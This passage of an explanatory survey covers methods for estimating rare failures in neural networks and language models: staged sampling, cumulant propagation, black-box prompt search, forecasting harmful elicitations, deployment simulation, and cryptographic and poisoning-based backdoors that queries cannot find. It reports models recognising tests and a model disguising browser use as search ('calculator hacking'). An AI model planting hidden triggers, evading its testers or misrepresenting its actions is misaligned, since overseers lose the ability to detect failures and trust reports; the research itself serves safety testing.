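The gradient methods also used more computation than the budget suggests. Both need backward passes, and MHIS processed 98,304 texts, including those it discarded. The gradient methods need a new run for every target, while blind sampling and QLD can use the same texts for all of them. For 256 targets, ITGIS needs about 17 million texts. The same number of blind draws would produce about 17 hits on each target whose probability is 10⁻⁶, enough to estimate that probability to within about 25%. The gradient methods are therefore most useful to a tester who cares about a few specific outputs, or about outputs much rarer than one in a million.

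Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the task is simplified. Real prompts don't consist of independent random tokens, and a developer worried about a single token could block it. The failures that matter usually involve many tokens or a series of actions.

### Staged sampling among activations

The loss is infinite if the estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve that turned zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu point out that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. In July 2026, they repeated the experiment without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results.

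Without the adjustment, the importance samplers are penalized for estimates of zero, which both methods often returned for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's alternative, GA-AMLS, applies staged sampling to the final activations and uses the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token as the severity score.

The method starts by fitting a probability distribution to activations from real texts. It then takes 2,000 activation vectors through the stages. Each stage keeps about 40% of the vectors, copies them to restore the population, and moves every vector through 900 small random steps. At this rate, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages. The steps follow the fitted distribution's gradient, not the network's. This keeps the vectors close to typical activations while the rising selection threshold pushes them towards the target.

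The score changes smoothly with each of the 512 numbers in a vector, but not with changes to text. However, as with any search in a hidden layer, the vectors may not correspond to any real input, so GA-AMLS, like QLD, produces an estimate but no violating text.

Parulekar and Liu scored the methods in two ways. Under the symmetric loss, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten costs about 3 in either direction. The other loss is much harsher on estimates that are too low, and for estimates above zero it is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's. The averages are:

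| Method | Symmetric: 1 layer | Symmetric: 2 layers | Symmetric: 4 layers | Harsher on low: 1 layer | Harsher on low: 2 layers | Harsher on low: 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The importance samplers did best in 2024 but are now far behind. GA-AMLS does best under the symmetric loss, although it barely beats QLD on the two-layer model. The gap there is small because of the hexadecimal texts. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averages 19 and QLD averages 52. Under the harsher loss, QLD does best on all three models because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

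The choice of loss therefore depends on what the estimate is for. A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low, while a tester deciding which of many possible failures to investigate needs estimates that are neither far too high nor far too low. Multiplying the GA-AMLS estimates by ten as a safety margin would correct the small underestimates but not the worst ones, which are more than a thousand times too low.

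Those large errors come mainly from the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 hexadecimal targets with distributions that gave extreme activations different probabilities. With a bell curve, which makes extreme activations very unlikely, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The share fell to 8%, or one target, with the heavier-tailed distribution from their main experiment, and to zero with a still heavier-tailed one. Running the method again doesn't reveal the problem, because estimates for the same token hardly varied even when they were far from the truth.

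The ground-truth probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion texts, so its measured probability has a typical error of 48%. GA-AMLS still beat QLD under the symmetric loss on tokens that appeared between 50 and 200 times, where the typical error is at most 14%. Its advantage disappeared on the two larger models for tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

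GA-AMLS also takes much more computation. On the two-layer model, it took 408 seconds per target, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD once the shared activations were available. Judging by Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, one GA-AMLS estimate takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 7.6 million texts. For 256 targets, that is nearly two billion texts, almost half as many as were used to measure the true probabilities. Blind sampling with that many texts would estimate even a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within about 25%, far more accurately than GA-AMLS usually does.

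A tester interested in all 256 targets would therefore do better with blind sampling on models this small. GA-AMLS should compare better as models grow, because each of its steps repeats only the network's last calculation, while a blind draw runs every layer. Parulekar and Liu have not tested it on a model with more than four layers.

### An average calculated without running the network

QLD and GA-AMLS both start by running the model on thousands of texts. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a network's average output from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without running the network. Their networks are plain layered ones like the toy network, but much wider and with random rather than trained weights.

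In a two-neuron example, the input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron applies the ReLU to x and the other applies it to −x, and the output is the sum of their activations. Standard formulas give each activation a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so the output's mean is 0.80. The neurons are never active together, so their covariance is −0.16 and the output's variance is 0.36. If they were independent, it would be 0.68.

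The mean and variance still don't describe the output fully. Suppose an output above 3 counts as a failure. Under a bell curve with this mean and variance, the probability of failure would be about one in 8,000, but it is actually one in 370. The estimate is too low because a bell curve is symmetrical, while the output can never be negative and has a long tail on the high side.

Cumulants are a series of numbers that capture such differences. The first is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and the third measures lopsidedness, including the kind that involves several neurons at once. For a bell curve, every cumulant after the second is zero. The method, called cumulant propagation, tracks them through the network up to some order K:

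1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step is exact if the cumulants going in are exact.
3. At each activation function, estimate the cumulants of the activations, ignoring most of those above order K.
4. Repeat for every layer and read off the mean of the output.

Ignoring the higher cumulants works in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums roughly follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Their proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of their experiments used the ReLU.

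With K = 3, the third-order cumulants of 256 neurons already form a table of nearly 17 million entries. Compressing the table reduces the work by a factor of about n. For small enough ε, the compressed version takes on the order of n/ε² operations to reach a typical error of ε. Sampling takes n²/ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each.

### Accuracy for the same computation

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested their methods on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, using 2³⁴ samples to compute the reference averages and comparing methods by the number of arithmetic operations. Their best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, the method was worse than sampling once K reached 4, because its errors build up from layer to layer while sampling is equally accurate at any depth. The method also works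 less well on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

The advantage shrinks, and often disappears, when measured in clock time. The code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it handles inefficiently. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect better code to fix this, but for now only their networks with two hidden layers show a clear gain in clock time.

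Another test applied the method to rare events by replacing the last activation function with a threshold that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. With K = 3 and four hidden layers, the calculation took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. For probabilities near 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too small for that many samples to measure, the relative error was under 30%. Blind sampling would need about six million samples to do as well. The method did better than the alternatives for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but below that it was little better than guessing zero.

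Cumulant propagation estimates averages and doesn't find violating inputs. A tester might learn that one input in 500,000 pushes an output over the threshold, but not which inputs do, so they have no failing case to rerun or show a developer. The error guarantee also holds only on average over random weights, so it doesn't cover a network whose weights someone chose in order to hide a failure.

### From random weights to trained ones

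Training changes the weights so that the higher cumulants matter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction, and says the harder step is updating the estimate as training changes the network. In the only training in the 2026 experiments, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a tiny network, eight neurons wide, to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, using cumulant propagation to calculate the error. This worked slightly worse than ordinary training, possibly because cumulant propagation loses accuracy as the weights stop being random.

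Researchers at the Alignment Research Center conjecture that for every network architecture, trained networks included, some method can estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling in about the same time. *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. The method must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. It can use the weights and a description of the network's structure. The description may be about as long as the weights and need not make sense to a person.

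The hope is that a method able to match sampling on every network would far outperform it on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ draws to see one failure. A tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability with about a million draws, or three million in total, and multiply the results. If the conditions were not independent, the product could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. QLD's estimates are similarly less accurate when its two parts are related.

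A description is useful only if someone can find it, so one version of the conjecture is that a second program could build the description during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

So far there is little evidence for the conjecture beyond random networks and similar mathematical problems. Even for a network with one hidden layer and a trained output layer, the researchers don't expect cumulant propagation to work, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. In 2025 they reported a partial solution using a different method. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says the organisation does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. Real inputs are also a problem because nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions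 people ask a chatbot. The organisation has started a public contest to improve its methods, but the contest is about random networks.

The same account gives a reason why the weights alone may never be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code in a reasonable time than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this thoroughly, a tester with white-box access would learn no more than one with black-box access. The researchers propose recording the network's structure while training creates it, but this requires the developer's cooperation from the start, and a tester who receives only the finished weights would not have that record.

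## Estimating rare behaviour of language models from their answers alone

Outside testers who see only a language model's answers can still use staged sampling, but they must be able to change a prompt slightly and know how likely the changed prompt is. Nobody has a formula for the probability of the prompts people write. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by inventing a distribution of prompts. Their method, RareTrap, builds each prompt from random numbers.

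### From random numbers to a prompt

A language model represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives the token a position in space. RareTrap uses the embeddings of an openly available model, the surrogate. It draws 200 numbers from a bell curve, converts them into 40 positions in the surrogate's embedding space, and replaces each position with the nearest token. The tester sends the resulting text to the target model.

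If z is the vector of 200 numbers, the position for slot k is

μ + C^(1/2) Q Rₖ z

Here Rₖ rotates the vector differently for each slot, and Q places it in the surrogate's larger embedding space. C^(1/2) stretches the result to match the spread of real tokens, and μ is their average position. RareTrap samples Q and the rotations at random once and keeps them fixed, so a given vector always produces the same prompt.

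A small version has two random numbers, three slots and three words: "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0, 1) and "the" at (−1, −1). The average position is (0, 0), and we leave out the stretching. The first slot uses the vector unchanged, the second turns it by 90 degrees and the third by 180. The vector (0.9, 0.2) then gives the positions (0.9, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.9) and (−0.9, −0.2), and the prompt is "cat dog the". Moving the vector to (0.6, 0.7) changes the prompt to "dog dog the".

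A small move in the vector therefore tends to change only some of the words, and the bell curve gives the relative likelihood of the old and new vectors. The drawback is that the prompts are short, meaningless strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request.

### Scoring the answers

Eshra and colleagues tested two behaviours that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They score repetition as 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the answer that are distinct. For example, "ha ho ha ho ha ho ha ho" has seven pairs, six triples and five runs of four, with only two distinct sequences of each length, so it scores 1 − (2/7)(2/6)(2/5), or 0.96. Eight copies of "ha" would score 0.995, above the 0.99 threshold for extreme repetition.

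As in the earlier example of staged sampling, the first stage uses 1,000 calls and each later stage uses 900. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause the behaviour, RareTrap stops early and reports the fraction that did.

A run on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 shows how the length score guides the search. The median answer to the first 1,000 prompts had 375 tokens, and the 100 longest had at least 637. The prompts that produced those 100 answers were used to make new prompts, whose median answer had 739 tokens. The next level was 1,267 tokens, and 93% of the prompts in the final set produced answers that ran to the limit. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.0093, from 2,800 calls. The score only had to guide the search to answers of about 1,300 tokens, because this model rarely stopped beyond that length.

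### Ten open-weight models

Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with published weights, using two surrogates and both behaviours for each, and every one of the 40 runs reached the threshold. For eight of the models, one surrogate was the target itself and the other was Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. The estimated probabilities were:

| Target | Long answer: own embeddings | Long answer: Qwen3-0.6B | Repetition: own embeddings | Repetition: Qwen3-0.6B |
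|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.995 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.445 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.160 | 0.455 | 0.225 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 | 0.575 | 0.018 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 | 0.485 | 0.064 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.027 | 0.074 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0039 | 0.016 | 0.0073 | 0.023 |
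| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.00041 | 0.0061 |

In 16 of the 40 runs, RareTrap needed only 200 calls because it took the shortcut, which is ordinary random sampling of common behaviour. The other 24 runs took between 1,900 and 3,700 calls. Staging saved little when the probability was around 2%. For Mistral's long answers with its own embeddings, 1,900 random draws would give about 36 hits and a typical error of 16%, compared with 12% at best for RareTrap. Staging saved much more for Qwen3-14B's repetition with its own embeddings, where the probability was 0.00041. If the draws within each stage were independent, random sampling would need about 86,000 calls to match the accuracy RareTrap gets from 3,700.

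Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations, running RareTrap five times in each. The average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling in all four configurations, as did most of the individual estimates. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities tested, and have not validated much smaller estimates.

Another of their experiments suggests that single runs can be quite noisy. They repeated four of the runs with higher length thresholds. An answer that reaches 32,768 tokens has also passed 20,000, so raising the threshold cannot raise the probability of reaching it. But the estimate for Qwen3-14B with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate rose from 0.0039 to 0.0076, and the estimate for Nemotron-Nano rose from 0.0093 to 0.015. Unless the later runs used new random matrices, and therefore different prompts, these increases must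 come from estimation error.

### How much depends on the prompts

Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60. Nemotron-Nano gave a long answer to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own embeddings but to fewer than 1% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. The results also depend on how RareTrap converts vectors into positions. When Eshra and colleagues converted the same 100 vectors with a method that ignores how the embeddings are spread out, Nemotron-Nano's median answer length for prompts from its own embeddings fell from the 20,003-token limit to 592 tokens.

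Models can be compared fairly only on the same prompts, and even then the size of the difference depends on the surrogate. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the newer models Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar probabilities of extreme repetition, 0.057 and 0.050. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the probabilities were 0.0061 and 0.00088, a sevenfold difference.

The number of slots and the length of the vector also affect the result. For Qwen3-14B with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, increasing the slots from 20 to 80 reduced the estimated probability of a long answer from 0.010 to 0.00086. For the run with Qwen3-14B's own embeddings and a vector of 100 numbers instead of 200, the paper gives no estimate, even though the run made 5,500 calls. The level in that run stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row.

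Ties can cause this kind of stall and also bias the estimate. RareTrap counts every completed stage as a factor of 0.1. If 400 of 1,000 answers reach the level because many have the same length, the factor should be 0.4, so the estimate is four times too low. In the earlier password example, the estimate would shrink tenfold at every stage while the search made no progress.

### GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6

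Eshra and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a commercial interface. They tested only for long answers and used only Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate:

| Model and reasoning effort | Threshold in tokens | Estimated probability | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 0.013 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 0.00034 | 3,700 |
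| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 0.00023 | 3,700 |

These results don't establish that GPT-5.4 is 39 times as likely as Sonnet to give a long answer. The models' reasoning settings differ, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. If blocked prompts never count as long answers, Sonnet's rate on the prompts that got through would be nearly four times its estimated rate. Both models also generated text partly at random, so the estimates reflect chance in the answers as well as in the prompts.

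When GPT-5.4 reached the token limit, it had nearly always used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no text. A tester who saw only the text would have scored these answers as empty, so the length score depends on a count of the hidden tokens, a small piece of information beyond the answer itself.

Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Their test prompts of 40 tokens in mixed scripts are unlike ordinary requests to Sonnet, such as asking for a recipe. RareTrap is better suited to comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, for example before and after a repair. It also collects prompts that cause the failure, which a developer can use as test cases.

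It is unknown whether RareTrap works for more dangerous behaviour. Length and repetition rise gradually, and a program can measure them exactly. But if the failure is giving instructions for a weapon, a judge may give every refusal the same score, so the scores can't guide the search.

### Forecasting from the most extreme queries

Sampling many answers to the same query can turn a yes-or-no failure into a graded score. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the share of its answers that show the behaviour. If one query produces harmful instructions in 3 of 100 answers and another in 1 of 1,000, the first is closer to being a reliable failure, although a single answer to either would probably be a refusal.

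They use this score to forecast how bad the worst query will be when a model receives many more queries than the tester tried. For each test query, they calculate −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability, and plot the ten highest values against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit a straight line to these points and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability p of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Making the set ten times larger then reduces −ln p from 9.2 to 6.9, which multiplies it by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the forecast for −ln p is 5.2 at 10,000 queries (p = 0.6%) and 3.9 at 100,000 (p = 2%).

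Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

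Most of these experiments used log-probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to write a specific harmful sentence. This takes a single forward pass but requires grey-box access. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues used only the answers. They sampled 100 or sometimes 500 answers per query and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three for assuming that the worst query found so far would remain the worst. A forecast from 1,000 queries takes at least 100,000 answers, far more than any RareTrap run.

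With 100 answers per query, an elicitation probability well below 1% is usually estimated as zero, and if nearly every query scores zero, the method has no line to fit. A smooth line can also miss a separate cause of failure that never appeared among the test queries. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts with a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk.

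### Replaying real conversations

Jones and colleagues had models write their queries, whereas Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start from real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They remove the earlier model's last reply, have the new model write another, and use a third model to check the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. This is blind sampling, but from a distribution close to the one the new model will encounter in deployment.

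OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, its simulation of deployment predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven of the 13. The simulation also predicted rates fairly well, with a median error of a factor of 1.5.

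For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real service, so more conversations alone would not correct these errors.

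Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. RareTrap's prompts are much less natural. One long answer from Qwen3.5-9B included a guess that the user was testing how it handled gibberish.

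The simulation samples blindly, so the rarest behaviour it can measure depends on the number of conversations. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. That is still far rarer than the rarest event in RareTrap's published results, which has a probability of about one in 4,300. RareTrap has so far reduced the number of calls, but it has not reached rarer behaviour than a large blind sample can.

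Deployment simulation also uses more than the answers, because the judge reads the new model's private reasoning when checking for misaligned behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a version that outsiders could run, using 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks than for the others, probably because the old conversations contain few such tasks. A failure must occur in about one in 33,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

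In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Williams and colleagues suggest reaching rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This would keep the prompts realistic, but the tester would need a way to tell which conversations are risky before any of them has produced a failure.

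## Networks with hidden triggers

A tester can pick out risky inputs in advance only if something marks them as risky, and a backdoor may leave no such mark. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned condition that makes a model do what the attacker chose when a certain trigger phrase appears. On every other input, the model can behave exactly like a harmless one.

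### A 40-bit trigger

Suppose a classifier misbehaves only when 40 particular bits of its input match a secret pattern. There are 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. Each failed query rules out only the pattern it tested, so a tester who never repeats a pattern needs about 550 billion queries on average. That takes about 1.7 years at 10,000 queries a second and 1,700 years at ten a second.

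A large effort could still try every 40-bit pattern. A thousand machines, each running 10,000 queries a second, would take about 31 hours, and each extra bit would double that time.

A hidden trigger can be rare among inputs and still be very close to every input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a checksum. The checksum divides the input values into groups, and a secret bit for each group determines whether the number of non-negative values in it must be odd or even. With 40 groups, a given input passes all the checks with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. An attacker who knows the secret bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one value per group. In an image with 150,528 values centred on zero, that changes fewer than 0.03% of them.

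A tester who has the weights could find the checksum and read off the 40 bits. Someone who saw enough triggered inputs could also work them out.

### What queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues close both of these routes by replacing the checksum with a digital signature. Their theorem has four premises:

1. Unforgeable signatures exist. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a new valid signature in a reasonable time. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe there are, but nobody has proved it.
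2. The attacker builds the network. The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier.
3. The input has room for a signature of n bits and one extra bit.
4. The tester is efficient, meaning that the number of steps they take grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The attacker adds a circuit to an ordinary network. The circuit reads part of the input as a message, one bit as the desired answer and the rest as a signature. If the signature is valid for that message and answer, the network gives the desired answer. Otherwise it gives the answer the original network would have given. To get a loan approved, the attacker signs the customer's details together with "approve" and hides the signature in unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

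The altered network differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester whose queries found such an input would have forged a signature, which the first premise rules out. The two networks therefore give the same answers no matter how the tester chooses the queries, except with a probability that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

The same argument applies to a tester who has the weights and wants an input that makes the network fail. The weights contain only the public key, which can check a signature but not create one. The tester may still be able to tell from the weights that the network contains a signature check, and could reject the network for that reason without seeing it fail. In Srivastava's example, a tester who read the secret function out of the weights could trigger the failure in one query.

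The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n, so it doesn't give a number of queries for a particular network. It also covers only the planted failures, so queries may still find mistakes that the original network made.

### When the weights do not help either

Goldwasser and colleagues also hide backdoors from an efficient tester who has all the weights and the training data, but only in two simple kinds of network. In the first, each hidden neuron computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. Training fits only the output layer.

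The attacker follows this procedure honestly except when drawing the random weights. They choose a secret vector s and draw each g so that g·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding s to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by half a circle, plus some whole circles, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the neuron's output is 0.81. If g·s is 2.5, the output on the altered input is cos(2π × 2.6), or −0.81. Every neuron's output changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the label flips.

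An efficient method for telling these weights from ordinary random ones would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The proof also assumes that the network's output is never too close to the boundary between labels. The second construction uses a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and relies on a different conjecture, about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph. This construction can change labels in only one direction.

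Unlike the signature, the cosine trigger is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get s, then add s to any other input.

Training an ordinary network changes its hidden weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these two backdoors would survive that. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites later work that extends such results to pretrained image classifiers, as well as a result for one class of deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power.

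All these constructions let the attacker set the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is more limited. If training on labelled examples teaches a network the trigger rule, a defender with as many examples as the attacker can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn from labelled examples can't enter the network this way.

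Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. A harder rule multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added them up and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Under this rule, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than chance, even though the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

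The defender in this argument already has labelled examples of the trigger, which a tester usually lacks. Kaneko also tried to get such examples with an existing trigger-recovery method, for triggers that required several strings to appear together. The method needed some extra examples but worked in every run with up to eight strings. It failed in most runs with ten.

### The same clinical networks, read and queried

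In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) compared reading a network's weights with querying it, using networks small enough to print out. Each network had 433 weights and constants. It took eight numbers describing a radiotherapy planning request and decided whether to send the request to automated planning or to a physicist. A written protocol of four rules defined the right answer.

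The researchers planted the flaws through the training data. Four kinds of network had a confound, in which one rule applied during training only when another did, so the network could learn to ignore the first rule. A fifth had "drift", a spinal-cord dose threshold shifted by 3 gray. The sixth had a hidden trigger. If the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, a request that named a missing anatomical structure went to automated planning instead of to a physicist.

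Claude Opus 5.5 read each network's weights without tools or code. In separate sessions without the weights, it could send three batches of 50 requests and see the score and decision for each, which is grey-box access. The query test covered only some of the networks:

| Planted flaw | Found from the weights | Found by queries | Found by a simple weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four confounds | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
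| Drift | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Querying found the confounds and the drift in two to three minutes each, while reading the weights usually took longer. Each method found the trigger in a different network, so together they found two of the three triggers. Three networks are too few to show that either method is better at finding triggers.

The one trigger found by queries barely counts as found. Claude reported a window that was 4.5 times too wide, and only 26% of requests drawn uniformly from it failed, below the study's 30% minimum. The window still passed because the researchers had added many extra requests from the real trigger window to the test set.

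Weight reading also produced false alarms. On one trigger network, Claude ran out of time and reported a fault in a different rule. Its attempted repair left the trigger in place and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong. Claude cleared three of five healthy networks, two of which came from a pilot, but one of the three verdicts was a forced answer that it called tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth network and reached no verdict on the fifth.

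This trigger was far easier to reach than a 40-bit one. The allowed volumes ran from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, so a tester who suspected this kind of trigger could name a missing structure, keep everything else acceptable and try about 80 volumes, 4 apart. Claude had enough queries for that but didn't know what kind of flaw to look for.

The best detector was a program that compared the networks' decisions with the protocol. On 399,528 requests outside the trigger window, the trigger networks made 354 to 473 errors each and the healthy ones at most three. Running all 21 networks in the main test took 0.4 seconds. The trigger networks probably made the extra errors because they had not learned the window's edges exactly. A signature backdoor would add no such errors, and few real networks have a protocol that fits in a short program.

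### Broad flaws in stroke models

Querying a model works much better when the flaw affects many inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The subgroups contained 6% to 13% of the patients, so 100 randomly chosen patients would usually include several from the subgroup.

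GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. It could run its own code and get the model's numerical predictions on any number of inputs, but it couldn't see the weights. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest of the reversed effects.

A script written to find the flaws found all 24. The comparison favours the script, because its developers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, but it had no such list.

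Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed. Most of the failed reports described real effects, of which 412 were too small to pass and 79 held for at least 5% of patients but not on average. The other 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described effects that the program didn't find in the model. Even on the unaltered models, Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. None of the script's 45 reports failed, but this was nearly guaranteed because the script used the same measurements as the check.

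A user would therefore have to sort through many minor reports, though Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. The user can check each report with further queries because it describes something the model does on ordinary inputs, whereas a tester who finds no trigger has nothing similar to check.

### Recovering triggers from language models

Triggers in language models are usually words, which makes them easier to guess than random bits, but still hard to guess. One of Khilar's triggers, "Quartz ledger:", consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. About 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences are possible, roughly five million times the number of 40-bit patterns.

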